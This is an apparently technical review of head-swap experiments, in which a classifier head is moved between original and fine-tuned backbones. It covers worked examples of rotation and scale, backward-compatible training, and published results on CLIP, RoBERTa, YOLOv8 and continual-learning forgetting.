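They then used E to limit forgetting, penalising feature changes heavily along directions that mattered to old classes and lightly elsewhere. When the network learned CIFAR-100 in ten steps, it reached a final accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 40.4% when the penalty was equal in all directions. Forgetting was slightly worse, so the gain came from learning new classes better. Much of the useful change could happen in directions to which the old classifier was insensitive.

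Even a change along a direction that matters may leave the prediction as it was. Suppose the fine-tuned model predicts class c, and let m_k be the gap between the score of c and the score of another class k. On the original backbone, the gap becomes m_k − (w_c − w_k) · Δ(x). The prediction cannot change if

(w_c − w_k) · Δ(x) < m_k for every other class k

This holds whenever Δ(x) is shorter than the smallest value of m_k / ‖w_c − w_k‖, which is the distance from the feature vector to the nearest class boundary. If the gap m_k is 4 and the length of w_c − w_k is 2 for the nearest boundary, any change shorter than 2 leaves the prediction the same. Multiplying the whole head by ten doesn't change this distance, because both the gap and the length become ten times larger. So the large heads that linear probing produces are not more robust to a swap just because they are large.

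Swapped accuracy thus depends only on how many images cross a boundary. If every image moves nine tenths of the way to its nearest boundary, accuracy does not change.

### A rotation that loses nothing

Suppose the original backbone centers two equally common classes at +1 and −1 along one axis, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. The head predicts the class from the sign of an image's coordinate on that axis. It is right unless the noise changes that sign, so its accuracy is Φ(1/0.5) = 97.7%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

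Now let fine-tuning rotate all the feature vectors by an angle θ, in the plane of this axis and a second one, and let the head rotate with them. The fine-tuned model is still 97.7% accurate, since a rotation leaves every distance between points unchanged. But its head now points along (cos θ, sin θ). On the original backbone, an image at the class mean (1, 0) scores cos θ instead of 1. The noise along the head's direction is still 0.5, so the swapped accuracy is

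A_swap = Φ(cos θ / 0.5)

| Rotation | Distance each class mean moves | Swapped accuracy | Rescaled score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 97.7% | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.52 | 95.8% | 0.96 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 84.1% | 0.72 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 120° | 1.73 | 15.9% | −0.72 |

Rotation removes no information at any angle, so a retrained head would score 97.7% in every row. By symmetry, the original head on the fine-tuned backbone gives the same figures. Small rotations barely change accuracy. At 30°, it has fallen by less than two points, even though each class mean has moved by about half its distance from the origin. At 120°, accuracy is far below chance, which is evidence that the information is still there, since reversing the head's two answers would give 84.1%.

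The score also depends on how well separated the classes are. With noise of 0.2 instead of 0.5, a 60° rotation lowers accuracy only from nearly 100% to 99.4%, and R is 0.99. With noise of 1, the same rotation lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 69.1%, and R is 0.56. So a lower R on one dataset than on another doesn't show that the features rotated further.

In a large feature space, an arbitrary rotation almost always brings accuracy close to chance. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.04 in magnitude, which in this example gives an accuracy within about three points of 50%. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce an arbitrary rotation because it starts from the original weights. Two networks trained from different random weights don't share a starting point, so their features could differ by such a rotation.

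### Changes of scale

In the earlier regression example, the correct output is x₁ + x₂, the original head from linear probing is 1.414, and the head fine-tuned on (1, 0) alone is 0.884. The four pairings give these outputs:

| Head | Backbone | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| Fine-tuned | Original | 0.625 | 0.625 |
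| Original | Fine-tuned | 1.600 | 1.000 |

The correct output is 1 in every case. Pairing the original head with the fine-tuned backbone shows which features were distorted. The output is still correct for (0, 1), whose features never changed, but 60% too high for (1, 0), whose features fine-tuning stretched. Pairing the fine-tuned head with the original backbone gives outputs that are wrong by the same factor for both inputs.

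Suppose the task were instead to predict whether x₁ + x₂ is positive, using the sign of the output. The fine-tuned head on the original backbone computes 0.625(x₁ + x₂), which always has the right sign, so its accuracy is 100% even though every output is 37.5% too small in magnitude. The original head on the fine-tuned backbone computes 1.6x₁ + x₂, which sometimes has the wrong sign. For (1, −1.2), the correct sum is −0.2, but the output is +0.4.

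A pure change of scale can leave accuracy unchanged in larger classifiers too. If fine-tuning multiplies all features by the same positive number, the order of the classes stays the same unless the constants in b are large enough to change it. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024) tested this on small non-linear classifiers trained on CLIP features in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*. Changing the length of every feature vector had little effect on accuracy when the classifiers used standard activation functions.

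The loss is more sensitive than accuracy to changes in the scale of the features. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the correct class has a probability of 98.2% and a cross-entropy loss of 0.018. Halving the features gives scores of 2 and 0, a probability of 88.1% and a loss of 0.127. The prediction is the same, but the loss is seven times higher. Reporting the loss alongside the accuracy therefore reveals changes of scale without running the model again.

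### What high and low scores establish

A swap between independently trained networks can score poorly even when no information has been lost. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained the same autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, from different random weights. When it compressed each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers, plots of these numbers from different runs looked like rotated or mirrored copies of one another, with nearly the same distances between images. In a larger version, joining the compressing half from one run to the reconstructing half from another raised the error on digits from 0.66 to 97.79.

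Maiorca and colleagues trained a separate classifier head on each of several frozen image encoders, then moved the heads between encoders. On CIFAR-10, the heads averaged 95% accuracy on their own encoders and 11% on others, close to the 10% expected by chance. After the feature spaces were aligned using a set of reference images, the moved heads averaged 92%. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 82%, 1% and 62%. Almost all of the drop on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the orientation of the feature spaces. On CIFAR-100, the remaining 20-point gap could reflect either imperfect alignment or real differences between the encoders. The unaligned averages cover fewer pairs, because a head can move directly only between encoders whose feature vectors have the same length.

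How a head was trained can also determine the result of a swap in advance. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on SUN397 with a frozen random head and reached 66.5% accuracy. The same head on the original backbone scored 0.3%, about chance. This score doesn't measure the quality of the original features, because the head had no relation to them. When the researchers fitted a linear map between the original features and the head, accuracy rose to 70.1%.

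Ordinary fine-tuning falls between this case and LP-FT, whose head starts out fitted to the original features. The LP-FT head would probably do better on the original backbone than the head from ordinary fine-tuning, even if the two methods produced equally useful features.

The accuracy of a swapped head is a minimum for what a linear classifier can achieve on the backbone's features, because the head is itself a linear classifier. Another linear classifier might do better, so the score does not set a maximum. If a fine-tuned head scores 74% on the original backbone, the original features could already support at least 74% accuracy on the new task. If the original head still scores 74% on the fine-tuned backbone, the fine-tuned features support at least that accuracy on the old task.

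A head swap can score highly even when fine-tuning has changed the features. If the rotation example had a third axis that separated dog breeds in the original backbone, and fine-tuning set that axis to zero for every image, the breeds would become indistinguishable. A head that only separates cats from dogs ignores this axis, so swapping it in either direction would not lower the score. Only a head that uses the breed axis, tested on images labelled by breed, would reveal the loss. A 1,000-class ImageNet head is therefore a much broader test of what fine-tuning has damaged than a ten-class head, though it still covers only the distinctions between its own classes.

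### Where to cut, and what to control

The result of a swap depends on where the experimenter divides the network. A lower cut puts more layers in the head, so changes in those layers are swapped too and no longer count as changes in the backbone. If the head is the entire network, the swap can't lower accuracy. A head with several layers is also non-linear, so the directions it responds to can differ from one image to the next, and the limit of C − 1 no longer holds across a whole dataset.

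Changing the head can also change the features. Ren and colleagues point out that a two-layer head fits the training data better during the initial head training, which leaves less error to change the backbone during fine-tuning. Swaps with one-layer and two-layer heads would therefore differ in how the backbones were trained as well as in where the network is split between backbone and head.

The cut must be in the same place in both models, including on the same side of any activation function. A difference of one ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is enough to make features incompatible, because a head trained on features before the ReLU may depend on negative values that are absent after it.

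Experimenters also have to decide whether normalisation layers count as part of the backbone or the head. Vision Transformers typically apply layer normalisation just before the head, with a learned scale and shift for each feature. Fine-tuning changes these values, so experimenters should keep them with the backbone and report that they did. ResNets use batch normalisation, which stores running averages of each feature's mean and variance for use at test time. Running the network in training mode updates those averages, so the backbone can change even when all its weights are frozen. The stored averages should stay with the backbone that produced them, because recomputing them on new data partly realigns the features and so changes the experiment.

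A shift in the average features can greatly reduce accuracy by itself. Suppose that, in the unrotated two-class example, all the features move by +1 along the main axis. The class means are now at 0 and 2, but the old boundary is still at 0. The head misclassifies half of one class and almost none of the other, so accuracy falls to 75%. Subtracting the shift restores it to 97.7%. Running each swap with and without matching the average features separates the effect of this shift from the effects of rotation and other changes.

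Repeated runs matter more for swaps than for ordinary accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP five times on a fifth of the training images from a handwritten-digit dataset. The fine-tuned models averaged 99.3% accuracy (95% confidence interval ±0.1 points), but their heads averaged only 39.3% on the original backbone (±24.8 points). Models that perform almost equally well can evidently have heads that differ widely in how well they suit the original features, so a single swap is weak evidence.

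Chance accuracy also needs to be measured. O'Brien and colleagues applied each head to all 12 layers of the original CLIP backbone and reported the best result. With frozen random heads on the ten digits, this gave an average of 34.1%, although an arbitrary head should average about 10% on any one layer. Picking the best of 12 results probably accounts for part of the difference. Putting random heads through the same selection shows how high a score can get by chance.

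Two further comparisons help interpret a head swap. A linear probe trained on the backbone that receives the swapped head shows how much accuracy a head fitted to that backbone could recover. A swap between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed shows how much accuracy drops even when both backbones have learned the same task. If that drop is as large as the drop on the original backbone, the result mostly reflects how well one particular head fits one particular backbone.

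### Training a backbone to suit an old head

Most research uses a head swap as a test after training, but *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) made passing it a goal of training. The paper addresses a problem in image search, where a system stores a feature vector for every picture in its gallery and compares each new query with the stored vectors. A better backbone normally produces vectors that are incompatible with the stored ones, so the operator has to reprocess the whole gallery, which may contain billions of images.

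Their method, backward-compatible training, adds a term to the loss:

L_total = L(new head, new backbone) + λ · L(old head, new backbone)

The old head stays frozen, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Shen and colleagues call that term the "influence loss", and it is the cross-entropy loss of a head swap. It pushes each image's features towards the old head's row for the correct class. Since the old backbone's features suit the same rows, the old and new feature vectors for a class end up close together.

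In a strict sense, a new backbone is compatible with an old one if, for every pair of images, comparing a new vector with an old one puts images of the same class no further apart, and images of different classes no closer together, than comparing two old vectors does. Checking every pair is impractical, so Shen and colleagues required only that new queries find matches in the old gallery more accurately than old queries did.

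They tested this on face recognition. The old model had trained on half of the 59,000 celebrities in a dataset, and the new models trained on all of them. Accuracy is the share of known people the system finds when it wrongly matches 1% of strangers.

| Training of the new model | New queries, old gallery | New queries, new gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the old model | 0.0% | 76.9% |
| With the old head, on the old data | 67.2% | 73.9% |
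| With the old head extended to new people | 70.7% | 74.4% |

The old model alone scored 59.3%. Shen and colleagues extended the old head by adding a row for each new person, equal to the average of the old backbone's features for that person's photographs. They also defined an "update gain", which rescales accuracy much as R does but sets zero at the old model's performance instead of at chance. With the extended head, the update gain is (70.7 − 59.3) / (76.9 − 59.3), or about 65% of the improvement that reprocessing the gallery would bring.

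A more obvious method, penalising the squared distance between old and new features on the old images, gave only 0.5%. Shen and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too local and restrictive. The result must depend on the penalty's weight, since a large enough weight would reproduce the old features. The old head is less restrictive because it lets a feature vector move as long as the image stays on the right side of the class boundaries.

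Features from a deeper network, ResNet-152, were compatible with the gallery of the old ResNet-101, although the two backbones have different layers and share no weights. This is a clear case of an old head suiting features from a very different network. Adding a ReLU after the new network's features broke compatibility. On a face-verification test where the old model scored 77.9%, the ResNet-152 scored 80.5% against the old vectors without the ReLU and 34.7% with it. Compatibility also failed when the old model had used an ordinary softmax loss and the new one used a loss based on angles.

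The constraint lowers performance. When both use a new gallery, the compatible models in the table score two and a half to three points below the independent one. In *Backward-Compatible Aligned Representations via an Orthogonal Transformation Layer*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2024) attribute such losses to the old arrangement of features, which leaves too little room for new information. They add extra dimensions that the old head does not constrain. During training, they place a learned rotation between the features and the new head, so the new classifier can mix old and extra dimensions without distorting the part that must remain compatible. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) instead loosens the constraint by adjusting the old class positions that the new features have to match.

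Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, avoid compatibility training by comparing images' class scores instead of their features. Two independently trained networks may represent dogs in unrelated directions, but if both list their classes in the same order, the dog score is in the same position in both outputs. Each head has undone the arbitrary rotation of its own backbone. After centring, the C scores vary in C − 1 dimensions, which is also the number of directions a head can respond to. The method therefore discards any information in the features that the heads don't use, and its vectors gain a dimension with every class added.

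## What head-swap experiments have found

O'Brien and colleagues ran head swaps on several image and language models as a control for their main experiment, which tested a "task matrix", a linear map that converts an original model's features into those of its fine-tuned version. They fed the converted features to the fine-tuned head. To find out how well the fine-tuned head worked without the matrix, they put it directly on the original backbone.

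### Fine-tuned heads on original image backbones

The researchers fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 on eight datasets until accuracy stopped improving, and repeated each run five times. They did the same with DeiT-tiny, a much smaller Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, whose feature vectors have 192 numbers instead of 768. The datasets cover textures (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT and RESISC45), traffic signs (GTSRB), handwritten digits (MNIST), car models (Stanford Cars), scenes (SUN397) and house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN).

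O'Brien and colleagues reported only the accuracies. The rescaled scores R in the table are calculated from their average accuracies, with chance taken as one divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset (classes) | CLIP: fine-tuned model (%) | CLIP: fine-tuned head on original backbone (%) | R | DeiT: fine-tuned model (%) | DeiT: fine-tuned head on original backbone (%) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
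| SUN397 (397) | 74.5 | 65.3 | 0.88 | 55.1 | 41.8 | 0.76 |
| RESISC45 (45) | 92.3 | 73.6 | 0.79 | 89.3 | 57.7 | 0.64 |
| DTD (47) | 77.4 | 59.4 | 0.76 | 67.4 | 54.8 | 0.81 |
| Stanford Cars (196) | 82.7 | 53.8 | 0.65 | 50.7 | 5.6 | 0.10 |
| EuroSAT (10) | 98.3 | 65.5 | 0.63 | 98.0 | 70.4 | 0.69 |
| GTSRB (43) | 98.7 | 45.5 | 0.45 | 96.7 | 30.0 | 0.29 |
| MNIST (10) | 99.4 | 48.9 | 0.44 | 99.2 | 47.1 | 0.42 |
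| SVHN (10) | 96.4 | 24.3 | 0.17 | 95.1 | 23.8 | 0.16 |

The SUN397 head lost only nine points on the original CLIP backbone, while the SVHN head lost 72. Even R = 0.17 overstates how well the SVHN head performed, because a model that answered 1, the most common digit in that dataset, for every test image would score about 20%.

Picking the best of the 12 layers made little difference to the CLIP figures, because the last layer was best on every dataset except in some EuroSAT runs, where the second-to-last layer was best.

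The two backbones give similar scores on most tasks. Stanford Cars is the large exception, with R = 0.65 for CLIP and 0.10 for DeiT-tiny. Captions on the internet often distinguish between car models, while ImageNet's labels mostly don't. Linear probes also scored higher on CLIP, reaching 62.8% with a fifth of the training images, compared with 26.3% on DeiT-tiny with all of them.

More training data did not consistently make the fine-tuned heads less compatible with the original features. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20% of the images. Compared with these runs, training on the full data gave a slightly higher R for CLIP on seven of the eight datasets, but a lower R for DeiT-tiny on six of the eight.

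### The same swap on language models

With RoBERTa-large, the swapped heads were almost useless. The six tasks were to identify the emotion in a tweet, the grammatical phenomenon in a sentence (BLiMP), the type of a question (TREC-6), the logical relation between two sentences (SNLI), the purpose of an airline query (ATIS) and the purpose of a bank customer's message (Banking77).

| Task (classes) | Fine-tuned model (%) | Fine-tuned head on original backbone (%) | R | Linear probe (%) | Task matrix (%) |
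|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (6) | 91.4 | 25.5 | 0.12 | 58.9 | 66.0 |
| BLiMP (67) | 83.0 | 2.4 | 0.01 | 66.3 | 75.3 |
| TREC-6 (6) | 95.1 | 23.1 | 0.08 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| SNLI (3) | 88.7 | 33.7 | 0.01 | 71.2 | 76.3 |
| ATIS (18) | 97.8 | 18.6 | 0.14 | 89.3 | 95.5 |
| Banking77 (77) | 92.0 | 1.7 | 0.00 | 64.3 | 83.2 |

The probe results show that the original features contain the information needed for the task, so missing information doesn't explain why the fine-tuned head does poorly on them. On ATIS, a probe on the original backbone had 89% accuracy, while the fine-tuned head had 19% on the same backbone.

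The ATIS result also varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±13.8 points. About seven in ten ATIS queries ask about flights, so a model that gives every query the same answer could score from almost 0% to about 70%, depending on the answer. The swapped heads may have been giving nearly every query the same answer. Matching the average features before the swap would help test this, but O'Brien and colleagues did not try it.

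Pre-training may explain some of the difference between RoBERTa and CLIP. CLIP's training used the class token to match a whole image to its text. RoBERTa learned by filling in missing words, which did not require the corresponding token to summarise a sentence. The other language model in the study, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, is a sentence encoder, trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Its Banking77 head scored 23.2% on the original backbone, far above RoBERTa's 1.7%.

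But sentence-level training did not help much on other datasets. On HANS, a two-class test of whether one sentence follows from another, the fine-tuned MiniLM model scored 99.4% and its head scored 50.4% on the original backbone. On ATIS, the probe on the original MiniLM backbone scored 94.9%, above the fine-tuned model's 93.5%, but the swapped head averaged 21.6%.

### Heads that stay fixed during fine-tuning

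O'Brien and colleagues also tested two kinds of head that stay fixed during fine-tuning, so that only the backbone adapts. One had frozen random weights. The other was CLIP's text-based head, which they tested with fine-tuned backbones that other researchers had published. Since that head never changes, putting it on the original backbone gives the original zero-shot classifier.

| CLIP accuracy (%) | Random head, original backbone | Same, with task matrix | Random head, fine-tuned backbone | Text head, original backbone | Same, with task matrix | Text head, fine-tuned backbone |
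|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 0.3 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 60.4 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| RESISC45 | 14.3 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 88.0 | 94.3 |
| DTD | 3.1 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 40.8 | 72.5 | 76.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.7 | 72.0 | 78.6 | 58.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 |
| EuroSAT | 14.8 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 42.1 | 96.5 | 98.7 |
| GTSRB | 4.1 | 86.9 | 99.0 | 27.6 | 84.8 | 97.7 |
| MNIST | 34.1 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 30.8 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
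| SVHN | 17.8 | 67.7 | 96.3 | 14.8 | 60.8 | 95.9 |

On six datasets, CLIP fine-tuned with a frozen random head came within two points of its accuracy with a trained head. The backbone can evidently learn to map each class to whatever direction the head assigns it. This worked less well when there were many classes. CLIP lost four points on Stanford Cars and eight on SUN397. DeiT-tiny lost 24 and 17 points on the same two datasets, which are the only ones with more classes than DeiT-tiny has features. With hundreds of random directions crowded into 192 dimensions, the backbone has trouble keeping the classes apart.

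On the original backbone, the random heads scored between 0.3% and 34%, mostly near chance. Picking the best layer raises these figures somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain the 14.3% score on RESISC45, where chance is about 2% and DeiT-tiny scored 2.9% in the same test.

The task matrix restored most of the lost accuracy on every dataset, though accuracy on SVHN was still 29 points below the fine-tuned model's.

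On EuroSAT, accuracy after the swap depended heavily on the head. The fine-tuned models with random, text-based and trained heads all scored between 98.3% and 98.7%, but on the same original backbone the three heads scored 14.8%, 42.1% and 65.5% respectively. Low accuracy after a swap can therefore mean that most of the learning happened in the backbone, regardless of how good the original features were.

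The trained head did better on the original backbone than the text-based head on seven of the eight datasets, although it finished training on a different backbone. The way heads learn offers a likely reason. Varno, Petry and colleagues (2020), in *Learn Faster and Forget Slower via Fast and Stable Task Adaptation*, wrote out the head's weights during training by plain gradient descent. In the notation used for the gradients above, they are

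W = W_start + (α/N) Σ (e_y − p) zᵀ

where α is the head's learning rate, N is the number of images in a batch, and the sum runs over every image in every step so far. Each row is its starting value plus a weighted sum of feature vectors, with positive weights for images of its own class and negative weights for others. If the head starts at zero and the first batch contains equal numbers of each class, the first step makes each row proportional to the average feature vector of its class, apart from a vector that all rows share.

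The errors e_y − p are usually largest early in training, when the features are still close to the original ones. Unlike a frozen head, a trained head therefore partly encodes the original features, and this part still works when the head is put back on the original backbone.

### What the task matrix adds to a probe

O'Brien and colleagues fitted the task matrix M by least squares, choosing the matrix that minimises

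Σ ‖M z₀ − z₁‖²

over the training images or sentences. Here z₀ is the feature vector at one layer of the original backbone and z₁ is the final feature vector of the fine-tuned backbone for the same input. The head swap is the special case in which M leaves every vector unchanged.

The matrix beat a linear probe on all the RoBERTa tasks, sometimes by a wide margin, as on Banking77. The scores with the matrix are W₁(M z₀) + b₁ = (W₁M) z₀ + b₁, so the matrix and the head together form a linear classifier on the original features. For CLIP on EuroSAT, M has 589,824 entries, but the combined classifier has only 7,690 parameters, including biases, the same number as an ordinary probe. A probe on the same layer could in principle learn the same classifier, so the matrix's advantage must come from the choice of layer or from how the classifier is trained.

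The probes used only the last layer of the backbone, while the matrix could start from any layer, and O'Brien and colleagues reported results from the best one. For Banking77, the best layers were among the first five of RoBERTa's 24. A fair test would put a probe on those layers too.

For CLIP, the best layer was often the last one, which removes this difference. With 20% of the training images, the matrix beat the probe by 1.3 to 1.5 points on GTSRB, RESISC45 and SUN397, where both used the last layer. On Stanford Cars, the matrix scored 12 points below the probe. The fine-tuned model was also worse than the probe there (58.2% against 62.8%), so the matrix was approximating a weaker classifier.

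The small gains may come from the training target. A probe is trained only on class labels, but the matrix is trained to match whole feature vectors, which can also carry information about how typical an image is or which other classes it resembles. With a frozen random head on SUN397, the original features passed through the matrix even beat the fine-tuned backbone that supplied the targets, by almost four points. The matrix may do better on new images because a linear map is too simple to reproduce all of the backbone's overfitting to its training images.

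The matrix did less well with other backbones. It beat the probe on four of eight datasets with DeiT-tiny and four of seven with MiniLM. With DINOv3, Meta's 2025 image model, it did worse than the probe on at least eight of twelve. In their conference abstract, O'Brien and colleagues report close to fine-tuned accuracy on certain datasets and "marginal improvements" on others.

Accuracy also depends on the number of training images. On SUN397, it rose as the researchers used more images to fit the matrix, then fell sharply near 768, the number of features. With that many images, the equations have exactly one solution, which fits the noise in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by using many more images. They also fitted a single matrix for several datasets at once, keeping a separate head for each. Average accuracy fell from 92% with one dataset to 81% with all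 eight.

### Do poor original features explain the failures?

A fine-tuned head may fail on the original backbone when the original features suit the task badly, because fine-tuning then has to change them more. This would explain the differences between tasks, and the results on SVHN and Stanford Cars fit it. With 20% of the SVHN data, a probe on CLIP's original features reached 62.5%, against 93.6% for the fine-tuned model. On Stanford Cars, the head failed on the backbone where the probe did poorly and did much better on the other backbone.

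MNIST is an exception to this pattern. A probe trained on the original CLIP features with the full data reached 98.7% accuracy, less than one percentage point below the fine-tuned model, but the fine-tuned model's head scored only 48.9% on the same features.

The next table compares results across all eight datasets for the CLIP runs with 20% of the data. It gives R for the swapped head, and the accuracies of the linear probe and the zero-shot classifier rescaled in the same way. These two accuracies measure how well the original features suit the task. A value of 1 means the same accuracy as the fine-tuned model, which for the zero-shot classifier is the one trained with the text-based head.

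| Dataset | Fine-tuned head on original backbone | Linear probe | Zero-shot classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| RESISC45 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| DTD | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| EuroSAT | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| GTSRB | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| MNIST | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| SVHN | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

Except for Stanford Cars, the datasets rank in the same order by zero-shot accuracy as by swap accuracy. Across all eight datasets, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.93 for the zero-shot classifier and 0.57 for the probe. Eight datasets are too few to be conclusive, and zero-shot accuracy also depends on how well the text encoder handles the class names. Still, how well the swap works seems to depend more on how prominent the classes already are in the original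 features than on whether a classifier can find them there.

A probe can do well on the original features even when a fine-tuned head does badly on them, because the probe can use small differences. Suppose that CLIP's vectors for a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 differ only slightly, and that stroke thickness and slant change them much more. A probe trained for long enough can learn large weights for the slight difference and negligible weights for the rest. In full fine-tuning, the backbone can enlarge the difference instead, so the head can separate the digits without large weights. When that head is moved to the original backbone, the difference is small again, and the head's scores depend mostly on thickness and slant. One could test this by assigning each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. If this explanation is right, this simpler classifier should also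 do badly on the original features for MNIST, although the probe does well.

For DINOv3, O'Brien and colleagues reported probes but no head swaps. A swapped head is also a linear classifier, so the probe's accuracy is an approximate upper limit on what a swap could achieve. On SVHN, the probe reached 66.9% and the fine-tuned model 97.0%, so a fine-tuned head on the original backbone would probably lose at least 30 points. Newer pre-training has not made house numbers much easier to classify from the original features. On Stanford Cars, the probe was within a point of the fine-tuned model (93.8% against 94.4%). A swap could work almost perfectly there, but the MNIST result for CLIP is a reason not to assume that it would.

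### The original head on a changed backbone

The opposite swap, which tests for forgetting, is older. In *Learning without Forgetting*, first published in 2016, Li and Hoiem used it to evaluate ordinary fine-tuning, the baseline for their own method. They removed the old task's head, trained a new head and the shared backbone on the new task, then reattached the old head to test the old task. Their own method added a penalty when the old head's outputs on the new images drifted from their values before training.

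Varno and colleagues used the same pairing to follow forgetting from the first training steps. They took a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, trained it on CIFAR-100 and saved the resulting head. They then attached a new head and fine-tuned the network again, stopping at intervals to put the CIFAR-100 head back on the changed backbone. The new heads started with random weights whose standard deviation ranged from 1 down to 0.00000001, and they ran each setting with 15 random seeds.

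In one version of the experiment, the "new" task was CIFAR-100 again. The backbone already suited this task, so only the new head needed to learn. The old head's accuracy still fell at the start of training when the new head began with large random weights. It hardly fell when those weights began near zero, although the backbone's weights did change. The drop came from the errors that the random head sent into the backbone, not from a conflict between tasks, because there was only one task.

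In the other version, the new task was MNIST. With a near-zero head, the network reached over 96% accuracy on the digits after 50 training steps on a total of 5,000 images. At that point, the original head still scored 20% on CIFAR-100, which Varno and colleagues call notable because chance is 1% and the tasks are so different. Starting with a near-zero head reduced the loss in CIFAR-100 accuracy, but the loss was still severe, since a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 usually scores above 70%.

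Starting the head with near-zero weights helps because it delays changes to the backbone until the head has learned something. At first, the backbone's rate of change is proportional to its own learning rate times the head's, so doubling a shared learning rate roughly quadruples the early change in the backbone. Varno and colleagues recommend setting the two rates separately. In their tests, lowering only the backbone's rate improved final accuracy without slowing the first steps.

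Varno and colleagues were less positive about training the head first, the approach behind LP-FT. When they unfroze the backbone, accuracy on the new task dropped at once. They attribute this to large gradients that carried the weights past a good solution. The drop seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that LP-FT moves features very little. The learning rate may explain the difference. A rate that suits an untrained head can be too high for a trained one, which usually has larger weights. Users of LP-FT normally lower the rate for the second stage, but Varno and colleagues kept it at 0.01 throughout this test. They also plotted only one random seed, and they measured accuracy on the new task, so the test doesn't show whether the old head stopped working.

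### An object detector with two heads

A more recent result appears to show an old head still working after a large change in the backbone. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting*, Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) started with YOLOv8n, a small network that finds and labels objects in images, originally trained on the 80 everyday categories of the COCO dataset. They trained it to detect six kinds of fruit, then combined the COCO head and the new fruit head in one model.

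The network's layers run from 0 to 22, and layer 22 is the detection head. Gandhi and Gandhi compared training the head alone with training from layer 15 or layer 10 upwards. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. For fruit, a detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. The COCO score is an average over this overlap threshold and stricter ones.

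| Layers trained on fruit | Fruit mAP | COCO mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (head only) | 0.675 | 0.367 |
| 15–22 | 0.752 | 0.367 |
| 10–22 | 0.773 | 0.367 |

Training more layers raised the fruit score by almost ten points and left the COCO score unchanged to three decimal places. Gandhi and Gandhi conclude that the detector specialised without forgetting. They suggest that it has spare capacity, or that fruit and the COCO categories depend on different features.

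This conclusion depends on the COCO head taking its input from the retrained layers, and the paper is ambiguous about whether it does. One passage describes the COCO half of the combined model as the original head with the unmodified parts of the network, while another describes the head as relying on backbone features that may have changed. The researchers confirmed that the combined model contained the retrained weights, but this doesn't establish which layers the COCO head takes its input from.

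The identical scores are a reason for doubt. In the standard YOLOv8 design, the detection head takes its inputs from layers 15, 18 and 21. If the COCO head was connected this way, training from layer 15 upwards would have changed all three inputs. Some detections near the threshold would almost certainly have changed as a result, and two different sets of retrained layers would be unlikely to give exactly the same score. If the combined model instead kept a copy of the original layers for the COCO head, the score could not have changed and would not measure forgetting.

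Comparing the COCO head's raw outputs on a single image before and after fine-tuning would settle whether the head still uses the original layers. If the outputs match exactly, it almost certainly does.

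## Whether a new head can recover what seems forgotten

When an old head fails on a fine-tuned backbone, another head might still work. An experimenter can check by training a linear probe for the old task on that backbone, which tests whether any linear head fits the features rather than only the old one, as a head swap does.

### Representation forgetting

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) based a measure on this comparison in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. Let f_a be the backbone just after it has learned the old task, and f_b the same backbone after further training. Train the best linear head for each, W_a and W_b, on the old task's training data. Representation forgetting is the drop in accuracy on the old task's test data:

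F = A(W_a, f_a) − A(W_b, f_b)

A(W, f) is the accuracy of head W on backbone f. F is zero if later training only rotated or reordered the features, and negative if it made them more useful for the old task.

In their main experiment, Davari and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. They trained a ResNet-18 on one task after another, with a separate head for each task. The table shows accuracy on the first task, where chance is 10%.

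| Training method | After task 1 (%) | After task 10, old head (%) | After task 10, new head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Fine-tuning, network four times as wide | 83.3 | 21.2 | 70.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replaying 20 stored images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

With plain fine-tuning, accuracy with the old head fell by 61 points, but a new head came within about 17 points of the original accuracy. The choice of head also changes how the methods compare. Replaying stored images beats plain fine-tuning by 40 points with the old heads but by only 11 with new ones. Widening the network seems useless with the old heads, but it raises the accuracy of a new head by almost six points.

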